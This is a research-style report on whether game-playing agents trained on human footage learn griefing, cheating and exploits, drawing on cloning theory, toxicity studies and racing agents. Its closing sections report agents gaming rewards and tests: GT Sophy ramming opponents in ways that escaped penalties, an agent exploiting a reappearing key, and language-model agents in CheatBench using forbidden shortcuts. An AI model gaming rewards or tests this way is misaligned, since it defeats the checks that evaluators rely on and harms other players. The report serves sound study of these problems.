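# Do game-playing agents trained on human footage learn griefing and cheating?

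## How agents learn from gameplay footage, and what counts as misconduct

A game-playing agent is a program that plays a video game. Many recent ones play much as a person does, receiving the picture on the screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements. One way to build such an agent is to collect recordings of people playing and train a model to imitate them. Language models such as ChatGPT start out in a similar way, by learning to predict text that people wrote on the internet. Both approaches are attractive because people have already put an enormous amount of material online.

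In Minecraft, players dig up cubic blocks and build with them, often in a world they share with strangers, and some players blow up other people's houses. Whether an agent trained on footage that includes those players will do the same depends partly on how it learns. It also depends on what makes blowing up a house wrong, and whether the recording contains that information.

### Behavioural cloning

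The simplest way to learn from recordings is behavioural cloning. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tried it on twelve games. The task as they define it is short: take pairs of a screen and the action a human chose on seeing it, and learn how probable each action is given each screen. Write o for the observation (the screen), a for the action, and π(a | o) for the probability that the model gives to action a when it receives o. Training adjusts the model to make the following sum, taken over all the recorded pairs, as large as possible:

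Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the human took. It is zero if that probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the model is penalized most for ruling out an action that the player then takes. The sum does not depend on whether the action was good.

A small calculation shows what this rewards. Suppose the footage holds many moments that look alike: a player stands beside a house, next to a block of TNT (the game's explosive), with a lighter in hand. In a share q of these moments the player lights the TNT. If the model gives lighting it a probability p, the average contribution of these moments to the sum is

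q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero exactly when p = q. The best possible clone therefore matches the players' frequency, so if 2% of them lit the fuse, it lights the fuse with a probability of 2%.

To play, the program picks an action at random according to these probabilities, which researchers call sampling from the learned distribution. An ideal clone would light the fuse about once in fifty such moments. Its designers could instead have it always take the most likely action, in which case it would never take one with a 2% probability. But Kanervisto and colleagues found that sampling worked better in their games, which gives designers a practical reason to keep the rare actions.

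An agent also has many chances to take a rare action. At 20 actions a second, it takes 72,000 in an hour, so something with a 1 in 72,000 chance at each step has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in that hour. But most things worth doing in a game, good or bad, take a long run of coordinated actions, so this figure overstates the danger. Collecting a single log in Minecraft, for example, takes 60 attack actions in a row. A clone keeps such a run going mostly by responding to what is on the screen. After the first few blows the block shows cracks, and players who face a cracked block usually keep hitting it.

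This describes an ideal clone, and real ones fall well short. Kanervisto and colleagues' agents learned the basic rules and dynamics of their games but scored far below people, with under 5% of the human score in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Clones can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. In the shooter *Doom*, firing the plasma weapon leaves a long blue flash on the screen, so the flash appears in many of the frames in which a player is pressing the attack button. The model learns to fire when it detects the flash, although the flash is a result of firing, not a reason for it. Cloning teaches a model which actions go with which sights, and it teaches the reasons for those actions only to the extent that they are visible.

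### Learning from video that has no record of the keys

Cloning requires a record of the player's actions, but an ordinary gameplay video shows only the screen. In the OpenAI project *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way around this problem for Minecraft.

The first step was to collect a small labelled dataset from contractors, who played the game normally while software logged every key press and mouse movement. The best version of the system used 1,962 hours of this play.

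Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings to infer what the player pressed from the frames before and after. The later frames make this manageable. If a block of wood breaks and drops to the ground, the player was almost certainly holding down the attack button, whatever they wanted the wood for. A cloning model receives only the earlier frames, so predicting the next action in effect requires inferring the player's intentions. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth of the data that cloning did. On recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play might have been enough.

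The team then searched the web for videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They found about 270,000 hours and kept about 70,000 after filtering by visual clutter and game mode. The inverse dynamics model labeled every frame of this footage with a predicted action. Researchers call these predictions pseudo-labels.

The last step was behavioural cloning on the pseudo-labelled video. The objective is the one given above, except that the model conditions on the frames up to the present instead of a single screen, and the inverse dynamics model's predictions replace the recorded actions. Training a model with half a billion parameters took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

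Later sections call the result a base agent, meaning one trained only by broad imitation. It felled trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals, killed the zombies that come out at night and took rare items from chests in game-generated villages. No one had set it any of these goals. It did these things because they were in the footage, which is direct evidence that agents pick up habits from footage. Different footage also changed the habits. After further cloning on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables, the workbenches on which players make most tools.

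Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical reward) to train an agent that made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. During this stage they penalised the agent for diverging from the cloned model. Without the penalty, it lost skills it had learned from the footage before those skills could lead to reward. In this design, at least, the later training was set up to preserve what the agent had learned from the players.

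A pseudo-label contains only the buttons and the mouse movement, so it doesn't show whether an action was misconduct. A player who knocks through a wall to enlarge the kitchen gets the same labels as one who knocks through a neighbour's wall out of spite. Baker and colleagues counted it a strength of the ordinary keyboard and mouse that they allow "losslessly modeling the entire distribution of human behavior", which includes spiteful acts. They expected no direct harm from the models in the paper, but they wrote that as the method spread it would be important to look for problems such as "emulating inappropriate behavior".

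The 2022 base agent would have struggled to make TNT. To make it from scratch, a player has to kill creepers (monsters that explode) for gunpowder, dig up sand, and combine the two on a crafting table. The contractors made 5.44 crafting tables an hour, while the base agent made 0.19, or about one every five hours. The agent could have learned a griefing habit and still have had almost no way to act on it in an ordinary game.

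### The method in 2026

Lack of skill is now a much weaker safeguard. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) applied cloning to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The team chose videos that show a live picture of the player's controller in a corner of the screen and trained a second model to read the button presses from it, so they didn't need an inverse dynamics model.

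*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that learned from over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The agent finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a large open-world game, in 23.7 hours, then finished the main story of an expansion that was not in its training data.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, a model with 4 billion parameters that takes a picture of the desired result as its instruction. Pan learns first from video without action labels, then from a smaller set that includes them. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote on the forum Hacker News that Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of video, roughly seven times as much as OpenAI used for VPT.

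General Intuition may have the largest supply of all, but it is hard to compare because the available figure counts videos, not hours. In *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, Takahashi (2026) reports that chief executive Pim de Witte said the company's models learn from billions of action-labelled videos. The videos come from its sister firm Medal, where players upload clips of their own play.

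These systems differ in ways that matter later in this report, and Pan differs noticeably from plain cloning. But they all learn to play from large numbers of human players, and some can follow a plan through hours of a game.

### Griefing, cheating, exploits and in-rules aggression

"Bad behaviour in games" covers several things that an agent would pick up in different ways, if it picked them up at all.

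Griefing is play that spoils the game for others. A Minecraft player who pours lava over a stranger's farm is griefing, and so is a player in a team game who sabotages their own side. *Defining Grief Play in MMORPGs* (2004), by Chek Yang Foo and Elina Koivisto, studies massively multiplayer online role-playing games and defines grief play as play that disrupts another player's experience of the game, usually on purpose. Intent is not always required, because the paper also recognises what it calls greed play, in which a player takes all the benefit and leaves others worse off without setting out to disrupt anything. The definition therefore rests on the effect on other people and, in most cases, on the player's intention, rather than on a list of forbidden actions. Such a list would be hard to write because nearly anything a game lets players do can be used to annoy someone.

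Cheating means gaining an advantage by forbidden means. The standard example is an aimbot, a program that automatically points the player's weapon at opponents. The offence is running this software alongside the game, which limits what an agent could learn by cloning the recording. The agent might learn to swing its aim onto a target with unnatural speed, because that movement appears in the screen and mouse data, but it would not learn to install an aimbot. Whether an agent that copied superhuman aim from a cheat is itself cheating probably depends on what the server allows agents to do.

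An exploit is a flaw in the game that gives a player an advantage its designers did not intend, such as a bug that duplicates valuable items. Using one is not always misconduct. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, use glitches openly, and their communities have rules about which glitches are allowed in each kind of run. But flooding a shared server's economy with duplicated diamonds is misconduct. This difference is somewhat relevant to current training data, because Magne and colleagues note that the controller displays they relied on were at first used mainly by speedrunners, although many other players now use them.

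In-rules aggression is violence or hard competition that the game invites, such as shooting opponents in a shooter or VPT's zombie-killing. An agent that learns from footage of a shooter to shoot its opponents has learned the game, and those opponents have no grounds for complaint. From here on, "misconduct" means griefing, cheating and the abusive use of exploits, and excludes in-rules aggression.

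### One block of TNT

Griefing is harder to tell apart from ordinary play on screen than these definitions may suggest. For example, footage of a Minecraft player blowing up the wall of a wooden house with TNT could show either.

In Minecraft, whether destroying a house counts as griefing depends on who owns it, which the blocks don't show. Destroying a house that someone else spent a week building is a clear case of griefing, but a player who demolishes their own house to make room for something bigger is not griefing.

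Even if the house belongs to someone else, the owner may have asked for help clearing the plot, or the two players may be friends filming a prank they both agreed to, in which case there is no victim. They could have agreed by voice or in a chat the day before.

Without an agreement, the explosion is griefing on most shared servers, and the player can expect a ban. On "anarchy" servers, however, the operators set few or no rules, and everyone who joins knows that anything they build may be destroyed. The same explosion there is much closer to in-rules aggression. Players on these servers often still call it griefing, but the owner of the build accepted the risk by joining.

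In all of these cases, the pixels and key presses can be identical, so an inverse dynamics model would correctly give them the same labels.

An agent trained by cloning could destroy other people's houses even if no player in the footage ever did. Imagine 100 recorded moments in which a player stands beside a house with TNT placed and a lighter in hand. In 90 of them the house is the player's own, and 30 of those players light the fuse. In the other 10 the house is a neighbour's, and none of the players light it. If nothing on the screen separates the two situations, the calculation given earlier applies to all 100 moments, and the best clone lights the fuse 30% of the time, including beside the neighbour's house. These numbers are invented and no one has run this experiment, but the result follows directly from the objective.

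Real footage would be easier to learn from than this, since the screen may show a sign with a name on it, a line of chat, or a server warning that the land is taken. A model can learn to use such hints, although it may settle on the wrong one, as with the blue flash in *Doom*. Often the best evidence of ownership is having seen the house being built, so it matters how far back an agent's memory reaches. NitroGen works from one frame at a time, because Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier ones, so it can't tell who built the house unless the current frame shows it. Lumine 2 keeps 24 seconds of recent history and a longer record covering several minutes. That might be enough to connect a house with the player who has just finished it, but not with someone who built it last week.

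A human viewer of the same video usually has more context. The title may be "Destroying my friend's base", and the commentary may explain whose base it is and whether the friend knows. VPT's main models received only past frames, without the title or commentary. In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues also conditioned a model on the words spoken in the videos, which made the agent weakly steerable. Anyone judging a finished agent lacks the same context. A recording of its screen will show that a wall came down, but the judge will still have to find out whose wall it was and what the server allowed.

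## The case that agents will copy players' misconduct

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Edinburgh wrote that an agent trained to imitate a large collection of human play "will inevitably learn to imitate all behaviors" in it. They included malicious behavior and novices' unskilled play, and compared both with the toxic or unhelpful answers of a language model that has had no corrective training.

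"Inevitably" is a strong word, and Jelley and colleagues did not test it on misconduct. In their experiment, a cloned agent took three harmless routes in roughly the same proportions as players. Later sections describe that experiment and the nearest thing to a field test, the player-trained opponents in the racing series *Forza*. The argument for expecting griefing rests mainly on results from models trained on open-web text, and on simple probability.

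### The precedent in text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages and gave the first half of each to five language models to finish. The models, among them GPT-2 and GPT-3, had learned only to predict text. The team collected 25 continuations of each opening and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Its makers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition, like that of griefing, depends on the effect on other people.

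The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 82% to 90% for toxic openings, depending on the model, and 44% to 60% for harmless ones.

The second range overstates the risk of any single continuation, because each opening had 25 chances to produce a toxic one. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-2 with one continuation per opening and found that about 4.2% of the continuations of harmless openings were toxic. If every opening carried that same risk, about 66% of them would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The 2020 figure for GPT-2 was 48%. The two teams scored different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some harmless openings are much more likely than others to lead to toxic text.

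The models may have learned this from their data. The classifier marked 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic. Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents and, separately, on toxic ones. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

| GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 33% | 48% | 88% |
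| After more training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The output followed the data in both directions, although clean text did not wipe out what GPT-2 had learned before.

Five years later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a small language model from scratch several times, keeping the amount of clean web text fixed and varying the amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. On a sample of the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings, the model scored 31.15 out of 100 for toxicity without 4chan and 46.08 when 4chan made up 10% of the data. Because the clean text was fixed, the increase came from the forum posts. An equivalent test for games would add a known amount of griefing footage to the training data and count how often the agent griefs.

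All of this describes models trained only to imitate. It no longer describes chatbots, because developers now correct their models before release. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the same openings.

Further training can weaken the correction, however. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning. On about 1,200 toxic openings, the average toxicity score was 17.72% for the ordinary models, 41.93% for versions trained to imitate worked reasoning, and 31.37% for versions trained by reinforcement learning. Telling the models trained by imitation to avoid toxic content lowered their score only to 40.89%. Kini and colleagues interpret these results as a weakening of learned suppression, which would mean that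 the ordinary models already had the habit but suppressed it.

However, after preference training, the model that Li and colleagues had first trained partly on 4chan scored 13.02, while the one first trained on clean text scored 29.67. Early exposure to bad material may therefore make a model easier to correct (see the later section on filtering), but that doesn't help anyone who uses the model before it is corrected.

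In games, the precedent applies most directly to base agents. People can already download one, NitroGen, because Magne and colleagues published its weights as they stood after cloning.

### Why an ideal clone would grief

The previous section showed that an ideal clone matches how often players take each action in each situation. But when the footage comes from many people, the clone learns from griefers and builders together, and nothing specifies which kind of player it should imitate.

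In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested a simplified version of this problem by training a small language model on 10,000 encyclopedia articles from equal numbers of three types of imaginary author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. None of the articles identified its author. When the model generated new articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only have come from the third.

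The model wrote each article in the style of one type of author rather than blending the types, and each type appeared at close to its original rate. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to players. Write k for a kind of player, a for an action and h for everything the agent has to go on, meaning the current screen and whatever it remembers. The ideal clone's probabilities are then

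P(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) · P(a | k, h)

The first factor is the probability that a player with this history is of kind k, and the second is how often players of that kind take the action. Any model that predicts the footage as well as possible will produce the same totals, so the clone doesn't need to compute the factors separately.

When h is uninformative, the first factor is just each kind's share of the footage, and the agent misbehaves at about the average rate. Text models roughly fit this. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that, without a prompt, its model Gopher produced text slightly less toxic than its training data.

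An informative h can greatly change the probability of griefing. Suppose that 1% of recordings show griefing, and that the player stands by a stranger's house holding TNT in 50% of those recordings and in 1% of the others. For simplicity, assume that griefers in this position always light the fuse and other players never do.

Out of 10,000 recordings, 100 are griefing, and 50 of those contain the scene. Among the other 9,900, the scene occurs in 99. The house therefore blows up in 50 cases out of 149:

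0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099) ≈ 34%

Griefing makes up one recording in a hundred, yet in this scene the clone griefs about one time in three.

These numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. The figure drops to about 5% if ordinary players carry TNT past strangers' houses in 10% of recordings, and to about the same level if only one recording in a thousand is griefing. The answer depends most on how much more often griefers end up in that situation than other players do.

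If the clone got into such scenes as rarely as the players did, it would blow up a stranger's house in about 0.5% of its games, the same rate as in the footage. But people who use an agent choose where it goes. Someone might give it TNT to clear a building site next to a neighbour's house. In the footage, carrying TNT to that spot was evidence of what the player intended. Here it shows only that the user wanted the site cleared, yet the clone still lights the fuse under the neighbour's house 34% of the time.

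Other players' conduct is also part of an agent's situation. *Scaling Language Models* found that the language model Gopher wrote more toxic continuations when the opening was more toxic, and that larger models matched the opening's toxicity more closely than smaller ones. *GLaM* (2021) found the same tendency in another large model, built by Google. If game agents are similar, an agent that joins a server where people are already wrecking each other's buildings will be more likely to take part, and a bigger, better agent may be more likely still. This is an inference from text, but it suggests that misconduct isn't just a flaw of crude models.

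Even if misconduct makes up a small share of the footage, it could still fill many hours. One per cent of the roughly 500,000 hours used to train Pantograph's agent Pan would be about 5,000 hours, more than twice the amount of contractor play that OpenAI used to train its best inverse dynamics model. The next section considers whether training dilutes such rare conduct.

### How memory turns an act into a role

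How far back a cloned agent's input reaches largely determines whether it lights one fuse and goes back to farming or spends the evening griefing one house after another.

The agent that Jelley and colleagues trained works from 32 frames, about three seconds of play. Suppose a Minecraft agent with the same limit lights TNT at a house, turns around and walks off. Three seconds later, its input is the same as that of any player crossing a field, so the probability that it plays like a griefer falls back to about 1%. It may well do something harmless next, such as planting wheat. If it looks back and sees the crater, that probability may rise again, because the crater is a trace of what it did. Otherwise, whether it griefs the next house doesn't depend on what it did to the last one.

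Another agent might remember the whole session. Once it has lit the fuse, its history contains something that, in the example, only griefers do. The best prediction is that such a player will keep griefing, so the agent does too. If it leaves the first house alone, its history marks it as an ordinary player, and it leaves the later ones alone too.

Suppose each agent meets the TNT scene ten times in a session. The forgetful agent has a 34% chance of lighting the fuse each time, so it destroys at least one house in about 98% of sessions. The agent with the long memory destroys none in 66% of sessions and all ten in the other 34%. Both average about 3.4 houses per session, but the second agent's damage is concentrated in fewer and much worse sessions.

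A long memory can also make misconduct less likely. If the agent has spent an hour helping a stranger build a barn, and ordinary players do this 20 times as often as griefers, the chance of an explosion at the first TNT scene falls from 34% to about 2.5%. Someone testing a long-memory agent could watch many well-behaved sessions before seeing a bad one.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that this persistence comes from a mistake. In their example, one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Without that knowledge, the model picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the chosen box was always the right one in its training data.

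The DeepMind team calls this self-delusion, in which the model takes its own action as evidence about the world. Similarly, the agent with the TNT lit the fuse because of a random draw, but the act enters its history and then counts as a sign that the player is a griefer.

They propose having the model treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns from an action's consequences but draws no conclusion from having taken it. They add that the problem shrinks when the observations already reveal the hidden fact. A screen often shows what task a player is doing but less often shows whether the player is malicious, so the problem probably shrinks less for griefing.

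Current agents receive inputs that could lead them to copy misconduct. *Cortex* (2026) reports that a recent agent called P2P conditions on a history of 200 frames and on past actions. Withholding those actions may not help much, because imitators commonly learn to recover them from the sequence of images, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

Direct evidence of lasting roles is thin, however. Andreas's model wrote articles of ten statements, and Ortega and colleagues reasoned from a puzzle. Researchers have documented something much cruder in cloned agents, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem: the agent repeats its last action, without keeping up any role. A simulated walker, for instance, keeps repeating its last knee movement when it should bend the leg, and falls over. Many earlier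 projects found that agents given a history did worse than agents given a single image. The long-memory half of the argument is therefore a forecast, and it applies more to agents like Lumine 2, which keeps a record of several minutes, than to NitroGen, which works from one frame.

### Where play differs from text

In text the words are the actions, but most gameplay video must be labelled with the player's actions before an agent can learn to copy them. With bad enough labels, the agent would learn nothing from griefers or from anyone else. The labels are now good, however. Magne and colleagues read button presses with 96% accuracy, and P2P's public dataset has more than 8,300 hours in which software recorded the inputs directly. There is also little reason to expect labels to be worse for misconduct than for other play, since lighting TNT in Minecraft takes the same mouse click as opening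 a door. Nor would the cleaning that Magne and colleagues did remove misconduct, because they dropped stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time, and players are active while griefing.

Mistakes also do more harm in play than in text. An agent that turns a little too far sees a view that no player recorded, responds badly to it and drifts further from anything it has learned. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), an account of a competition entry, names this drift as the most commonly cited limitation of behavioural cloning. A scheme that needs hundreds of correct moves in a row could fail before it hurts anyone.

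An agent whose mistakes add up can drift off course while building a cottage as well as while griefing. A house may take an hour of coordinated work to build, but destroying it may take only a single lit fuse, so a clumsy agent should lose its constructive habits before its destructive ones. Agents are also getting better at recovering from their mistakes. P2P's training data includes some recordings in which people demonstrate corrections (under 1% of the total), and Lumine 2's agent can keep going through a story that lasts a whole day. Drift was a good reason to doubt that the agents of 2022 could carry out elaborate griefing, but it is a poor one now.

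The hardest difference to answer between toxic text and gameplay video is that the same act in a game can be fair or foul, and the video often doesn't show which, as in the earlier TNT example. Toxic text can mostly be recognised from the words alone, though judgements still vary. Gehman and colleagues agreed with the classifier on 88% of a sample of web documents and 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output.

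A defender of the copying view can rightly reply that ambiguity makes things worse, since an agent can learn harmful demolitions from innocent ones. But ambiguity also weakens other parts of the defender's case. The 34% figure depended on the agent knowing that the house was a stranger's. If it can't tell, the players' rate for houses in general applies instead, which could be higher or lower. The agent also wouldn't settle into a griefer's role, since nothing in its history would distinguish it from a player who is redecorating. An agent can still learn to knock down the wrong house from illegible footage, but it needs fairly legible footage to learn to play as a griefer.

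## The case that training for results is the greater source of misconduct

A sceptic would argue that misconduct comes more from reinforcement learning than from copying people. On this view, cloning tends to lose conduct that is rare or hard to carry out, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning to win will foul opponents and exploit bugs even if it has never seen a recording of a person doing so. Training on footage of ordinary players might then prevent more misconduct than it causes.

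### How cloning can lose a rare scheme

A perfect clone would grief exactly as often as the players did. Training only approaches that ideal, and slowly for rare events. Suppose players light the fuse in 2% of scenes of a certain kind, and a half-trained model gives that action a probability of 0.2%. The error lowers the average log probability in those scenes by about 0.028. If one frame in 10,000 belongs to such a scene, correcting the error would raise the average over all the footage by less than 0.000003, and almost any improvement in walking or aiming would raise it more. A small model, or one whose training stops early, may never reach the players' true rate. This objection is weaker for an agent trained on as much video as Pan.

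A clone with a short memory can commit multi-stage misconduct less often than the players it imitates. For example, robbing a stranger's storehouse might take three stages: scouting the chests, digging a hidden tunnel to them, and returning at night to empty them. Suppose one player in a hundred does all three and the rest do none. If nothing on the screen reveals the earlier stages, a clone that forgets them starts each stage with a probability of 1%, so it completes the robbery in one session out of a million. A clone that remembers the scouting will almost always go on to the tunnel and the theft, so it matches the players' rate of one in a hundred. Most real schemes leave some trace on the screen, such as the tunnel, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

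### How small errors add up

The classic objection to cloning is about skill. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

Let H be the number of actions in an episode. Let ε be the chance, at each step, that the clone departs from what the player would have done, as long as it is still in a situation that players get into. Count a cost of at most 1 for each step that goes wrong. By step t, the chance that the clone has already made a mistake is at most εt. After a mistake it may be somewhere that no recording covers, so assume the worst and charge the full cost for every step from then on. The expected total is then at most

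ε(1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ εH²/2

The total loss in an episode can't exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant factor.

At 20 actions a second, a minute of play has 1,200 steps. If a clone made one mistake in every 10,000 steps, it would lose an average of 0.12 steps a minute if it recovered from each mistake at once, but could lose 72 if it never recovered. Over ten minutes, the first loss would grow tenfold to 1.2 steps, while the second could grow a hundredfold to 7,200 of the 12,000 steps.

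The bound applies to griefing too, because a griefer's task is to do damage. A plan to join a rival team, gain access to its base and open the gates during a battle takes thousands of steps, and a clone that gets stuck halfway through does no harm.

But the quadratic figure is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic objective, which most game agents use. They found that the loss grows only in proportion to H if the player always does the same thing in the same situation and the model applies one rule throughout the episode. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari shooting game, with the total reward scaled to be the same for short and long episodes, longer episodes did not make the clone worse.

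Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the players vary their choices, as humans do. The growth is linear again if, roughly, a bad action can be corrected later. In Minecraft, a player can usually recover from a wrong turn but not from a fall into lava.

Where actions are continuous, as in steering, errors can grow even faster. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes exponential growth and two remedies. One is to have the model commit to several actions at a time, and the other is to add noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. Engineers can't add noise to the play in videos that are already on the web, though beginners' mistakes may serve some of the same purpose. Engineers who want capable agents will adopt remedies like these, and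 a clone that can recover from its mistakes is better at griefing as well as building.

### Playing the majority's move

Designers can also cut out rare actions when the agent plays. The usual tool is the sampling temperature T, which reshapes the clone's probabilities p(a) before it picks an action:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. As T falls towards zero, the agent takes the most likely action more often. If there are only two options, a 2% probability falls to about 0.04% at T = 0.5. The previous section's clone, which lit the fuse beside a stranger's house 34% of the time, would do so 21% of the time at T = 0.5 and 3.5% at T = 0.2.

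*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a low sampling temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the data. The researchers trained models on games from the chess site Lichess, leaving out every player above a chosen rating. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Weak players make different blunders, so the vote removes many of them. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers link this to less diversity in its data.

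A low temperature favors the most common action in each situation, so it could remove griefing in the same way if griefing were always a minority choice. But griefers can be the majority in the situations they seek out. If 3% of the recordings in the TNT example showed griefing instead of 1%, the clone would light the fuse 61% of the time at T = 1 and about 90% of the time at T = 0.2. A low temperature can also make an agent play worse. Kanervisto and colleagues got better results from ordinary sampling.

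### Fouls that no one demonstrated

The second half of the sceptic's case needs an agent that misbehaves without having learned from people. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes one, GT Sophy, which Sony AI built to race in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) confirms that GT Sophy learned from its own driving, not from human demonstrations.

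The agent receives a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, and it chooses how to steer and brake ten times a second. Its main reward was for progress along the track. With that reward alone, it could learn to stay safely behind a fast opponent. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars and a matching penalty for losing it, regardless of whether a pass was clean.

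Racing's rules about clean passing are vague. Human referees, called stewards, weigh who caused each incident and what it did to the cars involved, and they usually accept a little accidental contact. The game gave the agent a signal when two cars touched, but no information about who was to blame.

To teach the agent etiquette, the team first penalised it for any collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), this sometimes made the agent too cautious, so that it braked around other cars and gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained a version with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

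The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled incidents to train a classifier for blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent learned to hit opponents in ways that escaped the penalty. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public races, in July 2021, the team tested the latest agents against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The drivers said officials would throw these agents out of the real event.

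The solution combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. A second penalty, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at 40 km/h faster than the car ahead drew a penalty 16 times as large as one at 10 km/h faster. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where speeds were highest, a third penalty covered sideswipes on the straights and most collisions in bends.

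In July, GT Sophy's four cars received two collision infractions and a warning, while the four human champions received one infraction and won by 86 points to 70. An improved GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52 but still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, where the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Its driving was good enough for Polyphony Digital to make a later version a permanent part of *Gran Turismo 7*.

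Wurman and colleagues also retrained the October agent with parts of its collision penalties removed. The retrained versions were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The choice of practice opponents mattered too. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars, which made them uncompetitive. An agent trained to imitate aggressive drivers would probably drive aggressively, so exposure to bad behaviour can have opposite effects under imitation and training for results.

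GT Sophy shows that an agent can learn to ram other cars without an example from anyone, but not that this is more common than copying, because Wurman and colleagues had no cloned agent to compare it with. The nearest counterpart to one is the player-trained opponents in *Forza*. Anyone making this case also has to accept that the designers corrected much of the problem in a week by changing a few terms in the reward. Ramming helped the agent gain places, but the agent had nothing to gain from driving the wrong way round the track to hit a stranger, as a human griefer might.

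### An exploit the demonstrator did not know

An agent trained for results does not necessarily play the way the human in its example did. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) gave an agent one recording of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores chambers and collects keys and treasure. The player in the recording scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes.

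The agent used the recording only as a source of starting positions. It started near the end of the recording and practised, with the game's score as its reward, until at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point. It then started a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the game.

The finished agent scored 74,500, beating the demonstration by picking up more diamonds. A little over four minutes in, it also took a key that had reappeared after enough time, which let it continue by a different route. Salimans and Chen had not known that the key could reappear. They call this a feature of the game, but OpenAI describes it in the notes to the code as a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the old game on a modern computer.

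If the notes are right, the agent found an exploit that was missing from its only human example. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) presents such discoveries as an advantage of the method, which it says can find "new and exciting solutions that the human demonstrator may not have considered". The exploit harmed nobody because the game has one player, but on a shared server such a solution could be a way to duplicate diamonds.

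More recent agents also take shortcuts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current language-model agents on tasks where a forbidden shortcut was available, such as a file containing another candidate's answers. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. In a pair of chess and Go tasks, the agents could discover a way to get moves from a strong game engine. Two agents never tried to use it, and one tried every time. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues.

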